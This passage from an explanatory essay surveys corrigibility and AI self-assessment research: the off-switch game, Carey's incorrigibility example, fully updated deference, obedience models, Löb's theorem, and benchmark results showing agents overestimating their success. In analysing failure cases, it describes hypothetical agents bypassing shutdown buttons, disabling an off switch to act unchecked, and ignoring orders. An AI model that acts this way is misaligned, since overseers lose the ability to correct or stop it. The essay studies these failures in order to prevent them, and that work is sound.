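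They describe a reward function by a set of weights, w, one for each feature of the surroundings. Let φ be the average amount of each feature that the agent encounters when it follows the stated reward in the design environment. The probability that w is the intended reward is then

P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the agent's prior, β represents how good it takes the designer to be at choosing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have stated.

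Suppose the truck's designers tested it on roads in summer and never thought about ice. φ then contains no ice, so the weight on ice is always multiplied by zero and affects neither the exponential term nor Z. The truck's beliefs about ice therefore stay at the prior, and a stated weight of zero for ice is not evidence that the designers considered ice harmless.

The truck also has to use this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose each road step is worth −100, and the truck can either drive around a frozen lake in seven road steps, for −700, or cross it in two road steps and two ice steps. The truck assigns equal probability to an ice step being worth 0, −100 or −500. Crossing is then worth −200, −400 or −1200, an average of −600, so a truck that maximises its expected reward will cross. Averaging the rewards has the same effect as being certain of the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues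 therefore use a cautious planner that compares the options by their worst plausible reward. It would drive around the lake, because −700 is better than −1200.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and the design environment is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test environment is 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. In the simplest version, the robot has a separate feature for lava. An agent that took the stated reward literally sometimes drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design avoided it.

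In another version, two sensors always agreed about the terrain in the design environment, but lava looked like grass to the first and like the target to the second. The designer's reward happened to rely on the second sensor. The robot worked out that a reward based on the first sensor would have produced the same behaviour during design, so it went to a target that both sensors identified as one.

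The harder versions had no lava feature. Each kind of terrain produced its own pattern of 50 sensor readings, and the designer's reward was based only on examples of dirt, grass and target. When this reward used the raw readings, the method worked about as well as before. When it used a classifier that labeled every cell as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target.

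This is good evidence that the method can work, but the conditions were favourable. The robot knew exactly which environment its designer had in mind, and the simulated designer made only the kind of error that the method assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their cautious planner after comparing several in a preliminary experiment with the same kinds of features. The planner would also avoid something valuable, such as a pot of gold, if the designer had forgotten to mention it.

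The method also fails if the prior excludes the intended reward. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent what the designer wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that the agent have a prior over the true rewards and a practical way to update it, but someone still has to supply that prior.

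Inverse reward design does suggest a partial measure of correctness. The truck could report how much the value of its planned route varies across the plausible rewards. In the example, the value of crossing the lake varies by 1,000 points, while the value of driving around it doesn't vary. The dispatcher could take a large spread as a warning that the route depends on something the designers may never have considered. A small spread would be less informative, because all the plausible rewards could share the same mistake.

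### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure of its objective can also let someone else stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when it has a reason to do so. In the game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants to maximise the action's value to the person, U, but doesn't know U. Switching off is worth 0.

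Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting immediately is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the person knows the value of U and never errs, they will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The person's decision helps the robot in the same way as a simulation that might change the truck's route. The robot gains 4 by deferring, and would lose that gain by disabling the switch.

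If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This equals 2 when e is 0.4, so the robot does worse by deferring if the person errs more often than that. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, it should defer when e is less than 1 − p, its own estimate of the chance that the action is bad. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, it will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

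Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the value of its proposed action to the person could be positive or negative. A robot that is certain of this value will defer only if the person is perfectly rational. They don't think failing to defer is always bad, because a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should probably not give the toddler an off switch.

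They also consider a person who seldom makes costly errors, and a robot whose belief about U is bell-shaped with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring is then

σ² × s − |μ| × c,

where s is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what deferring would lose if the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

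A robot can be too uncertain about what people want, because if it has no idea, it can't choose a sensible action to propose. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its reason to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argues that an earlier attempt to restate the off-switch game as a game of incomplete information introduced an artificial setting. It proposes a signalling game instead, in which one player's move can reveal private information to the other.

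### What deference takes for granted

The robot's reason to defer comes from its own beliefs about U, so an error in those beliefs can remove it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, demonstrates this with an agent that is uncertain about the person's preferences but may also contain a programming error. ("CIRL" stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to maximise a person's reward while learning what it is.)

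Carey's agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programming sign error makes the agent value the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead. This faulty agent expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so it takes that action regardless of the person's instructions. There is a 5% chance that the agent is faulty and θ is 1, in which case it loses 50, and this contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. The other cases contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

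A shutdown instruction doesn't help if the agent can decide whether to follow it, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty agent still expects at least 2 from carrying on. The agent is uncertain about θ but certain about the formula, which contains the error.

Carey finds that the person can do better if the programmers force the agent to obey a shutdown instruction. The person then asks for the safe action and shuts the agent down if it starts the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the agent can reach the risky outcome by a path that avoids the shutdown button, the faulty version will take that path. The programmers could give the agent as much reward for being shut down as it would have expected from continuing, but this also fails if the agent gains even a little from avoiding the button, for example because it can use the button's hardware for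 something else.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general negative result for agents that simply maximise expected reward, even when they can observe only part of their surroundings. The result assumes, among other conditions, that the stated reward is slightly positive in some states that people regard as catastrophic. Shutting down brings a reward of 0 forever, so an agent in one of those states gets more reward by continuing.

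Carey accepts that the off-switch theorems are correct for an agent with the right prior and the right form of reward function. But people most need an off switch when something in the design has gone wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in an agent that has no incentive to remove or bypass it. The module would let a person who recognized that the objective was wrong shut the agent down, though it wouldn't help the agent recognize the error itself.

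*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an agent that learns its objective from a person will shut down when it should:

- The agent's observations reveal the hidden factor, such as the person's values, that influences their request.
- The agent is able to shut down.
- The person doesn't request a shutdown when it isn't needed.
- The agent knows what the person has observed.

The last condition is hard to meet. A dispatcher may stop the truck because she has just heard about a flood, and a truck without that information may misinterpret her instruction.

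A different objection applies even to an agent with no programming errors. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which presents an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that an uncertain agent may have a better option than deferring. It could learn what people want by observing them, then act on that knowledge without letting them stop it. Suppose the person in the off-switch game errs 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 6 − 1 = 5. If the robot could disable the switch, study the person until it knew U, and then decide, it would expect 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this possibility as a limitation of their model, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information.

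This does no harm if the robot really learns U. But it may instead become certain of the wrong answer, like the agent that became almost sure a fair coin was biased. It would then have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to accept correction. Defenders can reply that the fault lies in the learning process, which designers would have to get right anyway. But the off switch was attractive because it seemed to protect people even when the designers made mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes this more worrying, since no amount of observation can correct a false assumption about human error.

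### How obedient should an agent be?

A designer could avoid these problems by making the agent follow every order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such an agent with a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and then does what it thinks the person would like best. If the robot's model is right and the person sometimes errs, the robot that infers preferences does better on average. Eventually it obeys only the orders that are actually best. The less rational the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are poorer evidence of what the person prefers.

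The result reverses if the robot leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a self-driving truck assumes that its dispatcher cares only about speed, and scores slow, medium and fast driving as −1, 0 and 1. Fast is best if she likes speed, and slow is best if she dislikes it. Medium is never the single best choice, however much weight she gives speed, so the truck has no reason to follow an order to drive at medium speed. But if fast driving also crushes doughnuts, which lowers its score by 2, the three speeds are worth −1, 0 and −1, so medium is best and the order makes sense.

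Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model of what people care about is missing features is less obedient than it should be, and can do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model has extra, irrelevant features is more obedient than it needs to be, but still does better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore suggest giving robots a more complex model. In the example, a truck that already allowed for damage could have understood the order.

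How the robot estimates preferences also matters. It can choose the weights that make the person's orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using this method follows a person's first order if any robot that infers preferences would. It also takes the same actions if it has misjudged how often the person errs, whereas such a mistake can change the actions of the robot that would be optimal with a perfect model.

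### When a person's behaviour does not fit

If no preference the truck can represent explains an order, such as the medium-speed one, the truck could infer that its list of possible preferences may be incomplete. Milli and colleagues use this idea as a test. A robot that chooses the most probable weights should obey nearly every first order if its features are complete, so disobeying first orders often suggests that some features are missing. The robot can then become more obedient.

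Andreea Bobu and colleagues developed a similar idea for robot arms in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). In their example, a woman pushes an arm because she wants it to stay farther from her. The arm can represent a preference about its distance from the table, but not about its distance from her. An ordinary learning method picks whichever preference the arm can represent that best fits the push, so the arm may wrongly conclude that she wants it closer to the table. The new method also estimates how well that best explanation accounts for the push. If the fit is poor, the arm changes its objective very little.

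This is a goodness-of-fit test applied to a person. Suppose the truck's best explanation of its dispatcher's preferences implies that she will choose a certain kind of route 90% of the time, but she does so in only four of ten cases. If the explanation is right, the chance of four or fewer is about 0.00015, a poor fit that ordinary updating would not reveal.

The 2018 paper reports that the method reduced unintended learning in an experiment with recorded human interactions and in a study where people corrected a real arm. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the method to demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot how to do a task, and uses an arm with seven joints. These results are direct evidence that an agent can sometimes detect a gap in its possible objectives, although detecting the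 gap doesn't fill it. The arm avoids learning something false about the table but still doesn't know that the woman wants more space.

The test also depends on how the agent describes behaviour. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which a robot obeys for a fixed period, then acts independently only if its model has predicted the person's orders accurately. Suppose the truck's software records both "stop at the kerb" and "stop in the traffic lane" as "stop", and the dispatcher always orders the truck to stop at the kerb. The truck predicts "stop" correctly every time and passes the test, but it may then stop in the traffic lane.

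Even when the truck notices a poor fit, it may draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose its rewards ignore crushed doughnuts, and the dispatcher cancels runs that would crush them. The truck compares her past decisions with its reward records and finds that they disagree 45% of the time. If it assumes its rewards are right, it will estimate her error rate, e, at 0.45. In the off-switch game, deferring to her would then be worth only 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 it expects from acting alone, so it would stop deferring. If it assumes instead that its rewards are incomplete, the same disagreements are a reason to defer more.

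The pattern of disagreement may help the truck tell whether its objective is wrong. If the dispatcher mostly cancels runs over speed bumps, random error is unlikely to be the reason, and the truck should suspect that speed bumps affect something she cares about. But she might instead have an irrational dislike of speed bumps, and a consistent bias can produce the same cancellations as a consistent preference. The truck could ask her why she cancels those runs, but it would still have to assume that her answer reflected what she wanted.

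## Can an agent vouch for its own reasoning?

A truck that asks its dispatcher why she cancels certain runs still has to draw the right conclusion from her answer. Every check depends on the agent's reasoning, so one might want the agent to check that reasoning too. A faster processor would help the truck search further ahead and test more of its plans. But even an agent with unlimited time and memory would still face some logical limits when reasoning about itself.

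### What a formal system cannot prove about itself

Suppose the truck reasons by proof. It has a formal system, F, made up of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. F is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, which means that it can also express claims about its own proofs. Let Prov(P) be the claim that F has a proof of P. The truck could vouch for F if it could prove, for every statement P,

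Prov(P) → P,

or in words, "if F proves P, then P is true".

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that F can prove "if F proves P, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. If F is consistent, it cannot prove 0 = 1, so it cannot prove "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. F therefore cannot prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem), let alone that everything it proves is true.

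Löb's proof uses a sentence, L, that is equivalent to "if F proves L, then P".

1. If F proves L, it can also prove that it proves L. Putting this together with L gives a proof of P. F can carry out this argument itself, so it proves Prov(L) → Prov(P).
2. By assumption, F proves Prov(P) → P. It therefore proves Prov(L) → P.
3. That is what L says, so F proves L.
4. F can confirm that it has proved L, so it proves Prov(L). By step 2, it then proves P.

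More time doesn't help, because the theorem covers proofs of any length. The theorem also doesn't show that F is unreliable. A person may have excellent reasons to trust F and can add "whatever F proves is true" as a new axiom. This gives a stronger system, F′, which can prove F's reliability but not its own. A proof of F's reliability inside F would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that one.

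### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem causes more trouble when an agent must decide whether to hand over control to another agent that reasons the same way. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

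Suppose the truck acts only if F proves that the action is safe. A new version of its software follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. Before installing it, the old version tries to prove that everything the new one does will be safe. It can prove that the new version will act only on F's proofs of safety. It also needs to prove that if F proves an action is safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to work through the new version's decisions in advance, which would remove the reason for installing a faster version.

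The old version can get around this by using F′ while the new one uses F. But the new version can then approve only a successor with a system weaker than F, so each version of the truck reasons with a weaker system than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, but they consider the underlying puzzles only partly solved. They also leave open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it has to rely on probabilities.

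The old version could also limit the length of the proofs its successor may use. For any fixed length, F can prove that every statement with a proof that short is true, because there are only finitely many possible proofs to check. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and a maximum length of 100, there are about 10<sup>170</sup> strings to check. This method removes the logical obstacle but requires too much computing power, though shortcuts may exist.

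Current self-improving agents mostly rely on tests instead of proofs. Some coding agents edit their own code and keep the versions that score well on software engineering benchmarks. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), find that a version's score poorly predicts how much its later modifications will improve it. They propose judging each version by its descendants, which avoids Löb's theorem but requires building and testing some of them first.

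### Verifying a program

The truck might try to prove only that the new software never does certain things, such as driving onto a frozen lake. Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits such checks. It covers properties that depend only on a program's outputs for each input, not on how the code produces them. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

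To see why, suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program ever orders the truck onto the lake. Take any program, Q, and write a new one that runs Q without acting on its output and then, if Q finishes, orders the truck onto the lake. Applying the procedure to the new program would then determine whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

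Rice's theorem rules out a verification method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular one. If the truck's software can choose only from a fixed list of routes, the designers can check that no route crosses the lake. Engineers have proved much harder things, such as that the code of the seL4 operating-system kernel matches its specification. A checker can also return "unknown" when it fails to find a proof, and designers can write software in a form that makes proofs easy. An agent that accepts only successors it can verify will reject some safe ones, but the theorem doesn't stop it from accepting others. This is why Carey's proposal for a separately verified shutdown module is feasible.

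Strictly, the theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so one could run any program on a given input until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state and began to repeat. But even eight megabytes of memory have about 2<sup>67,000,000</sup> possible states, too many to check exhaustively.

### An agent that does the opposite of its forecast

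Suppose the truck has to choose between the harbour road and the hill road, and is designed to forecast its own choice and then take the other road. Its forecast will always be wrong, however fast its processor is. Forecasting with probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If the truck takes the harbour road whenever it gave that road a probability below 0.5, and the hill road otherwise, its Brier score is at least 0.25 every time.

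Self-prediction fails here because the truck's forecast influences its choice. The dispatcher could still run a copy of the truck's software, see the forecast and correctly predict that the truck would take the other road, as long as she kept her prediction from the truck.

Few designers would build such a truck on purpose, but milder versions are common. If the truck drives less carefully when it is confident, its chance of success might be 0.9 − 0.4p when its forecast is p. A forecast of 0.9 would then be much too high, because the chance would be 0.54. The truck can find an accurate forecast by solving p = 0.9 − 0.4p, which gives about 0.64. An accurate forecast always exists if the chance of success varies continuously with the forecast, but may not exist if the chance jumps. Suppose the dispatcher assigns a harder route whenever the forecast reaches 0.8, and the chance of success is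 0.9 on the easy route and 0.6 on the hard one. Any forecast below 0.8 is then too low, and any forecast of 0.8 or more is too high.

### Certain of being well calibrated

The ordinary rules of probability leave surprisingly little room for an agent to doubt its own reasoning, even when it can't prove that the reasoning is sound.

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day and sees the outcome before making another forecast. The forecaster is coherent, which here means that all his forecasts come from one probability distribution, conditional on what he has seen so far. Dawid then selects a set of test days by any rule that uses only information available the day before. The rule might pick every day with a forecast near 30%, or every day after a rainy one. Let p<sub>k</sub> be the proportion of test days up to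 day k on which it rains, and π<sub>k</sub> the average forecast for those days. If the number of test days grows without limit, then

p<sub>k</sub> − π<sub>k</sub> → 0

with probability one, according to the forecaster's own distribution. He is therefore certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run.

A bad record doesn't change this. Suppose the truck predicts a median arrival time for each delivery, so it considers early and late arrivals equally likely. Each median already takes past deliveries into account, so by the truck's own distribution the chance of being late is one half however the earlier deliveries went. If it is late for 80 of 100 deliveries, it has to treat this as a coincidence, even though it gives a record at least this bad a probability of about 6 in 10 billion. It still gives the next delivery a probability of one half of being late.

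A poorly calibrated forecaster could recalibrate. If it rains on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, for example, the forecaster could start saying 20% instead. Dawid points out that this is incoherent, because it gives one event two different probabilities on the same information, but he still thinks a forecaster should do something like it. He recommends that forecasters treat their own probability distribution like a statistical program, using it while it works and modifying or discarding it when its record is poor. Gelman and Shalizi give similar advice about testing models. Dawid admits that the incoherent procedure is not guaranteed to perform better.

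The statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but saw no paradox in it. In his comment on the paper, he argued that to have such a distribution, a forecaster must decide in advance how to respond to every possible record, including theories of the weather that nobody has published yet. Someone who had done this would already have allowed for a bad record and would have no reason to reconsider. Kadane added that no human could do this. No other limited agent could either, which is a good argument for letting such agents recalibrate.

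The forecaster's certainty can be justified if his model includes the process that actually produces the weather, because under fairly mild conditions his forecasts will then become well calibrated. Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be guaranteed good calibration whatever the weather did, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can be. In his counterexample, the chance of rain depends on the forecast, x. It is x + ½ if x is at most ½, and 1 − x if x is higher, so no forecast equals the chance of rain it produces. For example, it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 20% of the days with an 80% forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can still become approximately calibrated by choosing forecasts partly at random, provided that the weather can't depend on the result of the random choice.

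### Certain of finding the truth

A theorem that Paul Lévy published in 1937 gives Bayesian agents a similar certainty about individual questions. Suppose an agent observes a sequence of events one at a time, and the whole infinite sequence would settle some question. Before observing any events, the agent must give probability one to its credence converging to the truth. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that this certainty is a defect. Unlike Berk's agents, his have not left the truth out of their hypotheses, and they may give positive probability to every finite record.

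Suppose the truck assigns probability 1/2 to the gang eventually retiring, meaning that from some night on it never appears again. If the gang retires, its retirement begins on night t with probability 1/2<sup>t</sup>. Until then, or forever if it never retires, the gang appears each night with probability 1/2.

After the gang appears on night n, it takes n + 1 quiet nights for the truck to consider retirement more likely than not. If the gang waits exactly that long each time before appearing again, it will appear on nights 1, 4, 10, 22, 46, 94 and so on. The truck will keep changing its mind forever and never settle on the truth that the gang doesn't retire. Yet the truck assigns a combined probability of zero to this sequence and all the others that would prevent it from converging.

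Belot generalises this to agents he calls open-minded about a question. Whatever such an agent has seen, some continuations would raise its credence to at least one half and others would lower it below one half. He proves that such an agent fails on typical sequences if every finite record is compatible with both answers and only countably many sequences make the answer "yes". The same is true of open-minded methods that don't use probabilities. Belot objects that Bayesian agents have to be certain of success at a task where failure is typical.

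### What counts as typical

Belot uses a topological definition of "typical". A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite record has a finite continuation that rules the set out. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a property is typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set.

Meagre sets can be described with a game in which two players take turns adding as many nights as they like to the gang's record. A set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always keeps the final, infinite record out of it. In the example, this player can add quiet nights until the truck believes that the gang has retired, then add an appearance. This strategy keeps the record out of the set of sequences on which the truck succeeds, so that set is meagre and the truck's failure is typical.

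This definition suits an opponent who knows the truck's beliefs and can time its appearances accordingly, but it suits the weather less well. By the same definition, a typical sequence of coin tosses has no long-run frequency of heads, because the second player can always add enough heads to push the frequency above 0.9 and then enough tails to push it below 0.1. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues call Belot's topological conditions self-defeating because those conditions require extreme opinions of this kind before any data arrive.

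The alternative is to call a property typical if it has probability one. Success is then typical, but only by the agent's own probabilities, so an agent could seem to guarantee its success by giving probability zero to every sequence on which it fails. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) makes this look less arbitrary by showing that, for computable probabilities and suitable classes of questions, the agent succeeds on exactly the sequences that are algorithmically random by its probabilities. Roughly, these sequences pass every computable statistical test of whether the probabilities fit them. The gang's schedule of 1, 4, 10, 22 would fail such a test, since a short program can generate it. But real gangs do follow plans, so the result explains which sequences the truck has neglected but doesn't show that neglecting them is safe.

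The choice of definition also matters more for some questions than for others. In *Pride and Probability* (2024), Zaffora Blando finds that success is typical in both senses for several natural classes of problems. One example is whether the gang will ever appear, which a finite number of nights settles unless the gang stays away forever. She also finds that every sufficiently complex class includes problems where success has probability one but failure is topologically typical.

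### Can a Bayesian be humble?

Adam Elga replied to Belot in 2016 that Bayesians can avoid this certainty by giving up countable additivity. Under this axiom, the probability that one of infinitely many exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Without it, the truck could give probability 1/2 to the gang eventually retiring but zero to its retiring by any particular night. Every finite record would then be equally probable whether or not the gang was going to retire, so the truck's credence would stay at 1/2 forever. The truck could know this from the start and would not be falsely confident of finding the answer.

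Nielsen and Stewart made a related proposal in 2019. Gong and colleagues (2021) object that both proposals permit deceptive credences, which converge to certainty about something false. Suppose the truck gives probability 1/2 to a gang that appears on half of all nights until it retires. This gang will retire eventually, but the probability that it does so by any particular night is zero. The truck gives the other 1/2 to a gang that never retires but appears less and less often, with probability 1/(t + 1) on night t. If the truck faces the first gang, quiet nights accumulate after the gang retires, and the truck becomes almost certain that it faces the second. By its own probabilities, the truck therefore starts with a 50% chance of becoming convinced of a falsehood. Admitting this may be honest, but it gives little reason to adopt the truck's way of learning.

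Researchers are still working out which guarantees survive without countable additivity. In *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) correct a result from Nielsen (2021), who gave two conditions as necessary and sufficient for almost-uniform convergence. Convergence is almost uniform if one can exclude a single event, as improbable as one likes, so that in all remaining cases the agent reaches each level of accuracy by a fixed deadline. Khan and colleagues construct an agent that meets both conditions and converges to the truth with probability one, but not almost uniformly. For each level of accuracy, excluding some improbable event guarantees a deadline, but no single event works for every level.

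Huttegger's *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) instead considers only finite numbers of observations, and argues that this largely answers Belot's concerns. In the retirement example with countable additivity, the truck is never certain on any night. It assigns a probability of at most about 1 in 2,000 to the possibility that a gang that never retires will appear on night 10 or later and then stay away long enough to fool it. This probability falls to zero only in the infinite limit. The truck's attitude therefore looks much more reasonable, although it still depends on the assumption that an active gang appears at random.

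### Trusting one's later beliefs

These theorems about Bayesian agents ignore the resources that computing requires. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* shows that this can matter a great deal. A learner can list the possible patterns and predict using the first one that fits its data. This strategy always succeeds eventually if there are countably many patterns and computing requires no resources, but it can severely limit a learner that has to compute its predictions.

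Standard Bayesian agents also know every logical consequence of what they believe, which is why Savage worried about betting on a digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that doesn't need this complete logical knowledge. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day as it proves more theorems and computes for longer.

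The probabilities work like market prices. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, so a price of 0.3 represents a probability of 0.3. A trader is any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time, and the algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the inductor kept pricing statements of the form "this remote digit of π is a 7" at 0.2, although only a tenth of them were true. A trader could sell a share in each and gain 0.1 on average, so its profits would grow without limit. The inductor therefore has to learn to price them at about 0.1, often long before it can compute the digits.

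Logical inductors also learn to have accurate beliefs about their own current probabilities. Self-referential statements don't cause a contradiction. One example is "today's price of this statement is below 0.5". If the price were always clearly below 0.5, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying it. If the price were always clearly above 0.5, they would profit by selling. The price therefore settles very close to 0.5, and whether the statement is true depends on differences too small for traders to exploit. This wouldn't help the contrary truck, which would still get a Brier score of at least 0.25.

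An inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states this with limited precision. Let φ be a statement from an easily generated series, n today's date, and f(n) a later date. I is an indicator that is 1 if the inductor's probability for φ on day f(n) is clearly above p, 0 if it is not above p, and in between within a narrow band. Then

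E<sub>n</sub>[φ × I] ≳ p × E<sub>n</sub>[I],

where E<sub>n</sub> is the inductor's expectation today, φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, suppose the inductor thinks there is a 20% chance that it will later be more than 90% sure of φ. It should then give a probability of at least about 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to being that sure and being right.

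This is close to what the truck needed when it considered handing control to new software. Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the inductor never proves that its later beliefs are true. It only expects them to be about as reliable as their probabilities imply, and it doesn't rely on the exact probabilities.

But the guarantee holds only in the limit. Someone could replace an inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a million days. The truck might put the chance that its software has found a safe plan at 0.99 on each of those days and be wrong every time. The theorem gives no date by which the errors will be small, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. If the truck must decide tonight whether to rely on a plan that its software will finish tomorrow,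 it will learn more from how its earlier plans turned out than from the theorem.

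## How accurately do present AI systems judge their own ability?

A record of past forecasts also lets outsiders measure how well a system judges itself, and researchers have been collecting such records for large language models and the agents built around them. They measure three abilities: recognising whether finished work is right, predicting before starting a task whether the attempt will succeed, and reporting accurately on what is happening inside the model's own network. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might predict success from how hard a task looks, without any access to its internal states.

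### Judging finished work

According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. Current agents do much longer tasks and judge their work less accurately.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Each task requires changes to several files, and a solution succeeds if it passes the tests. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code. In a third version, the copy searched the finished code for bugs before estimating. The AUC again measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures, and guessing would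 score 0.5.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

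The Brier scores for these nine sets of forecasts range from 0.26 to 0.77. Someone who knew nothing about the tasks and forecast 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than all of them.

Seeing the finished code did not help the models predict whether it would succeed. In one task, a copy that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success because it doubted that the agent would find an exact name it needed. Another copy gave 82% after reading plausible code, but the code failed. The AUC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, although none of these differences is statistically significant with only 100 tasks.

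The bug search lowered the forecasts, but lower forecasts are not necessarily more informative. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount for good code as for bad. Platt calibration of the ordinary forecasts reduced their calibration error to 1%, compared with 30% for the bug search. The other two models' confidence fell more when the code was wrong, so the search may have found real faults, but again the differences are not significant.

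Newer models err in different directions. In preliminary experiments reported in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents tried to rebuild a program from scratch, given only its compiled version and documentation, and then estimated their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s when the real one was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points.

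This may not mean that Opus 5 is more modest, because it passed about 97% of the tests on average and so had little room to overestimate. Opus 5 and Sol both did very badly on one large program. They recognised that the work had gone wrong but still guessed scores of about 70, when the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models produce confident errors partly because training and evaluation reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits its uncertainty. If each wrong answer lost a third of a point, a guess would earn 0.25 − 0.75 × ⅓ = 0 points on average, and with a larger penalty, guessing would lower the average score.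 Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards to penalize wrong answers, because adding separate tests for false statements would leave the incentive to guess in place.

Their argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain the forecasts above, because a student who guesses rather than leave a question blank can still know which answers were guesses.

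### Predicting success before the attempt

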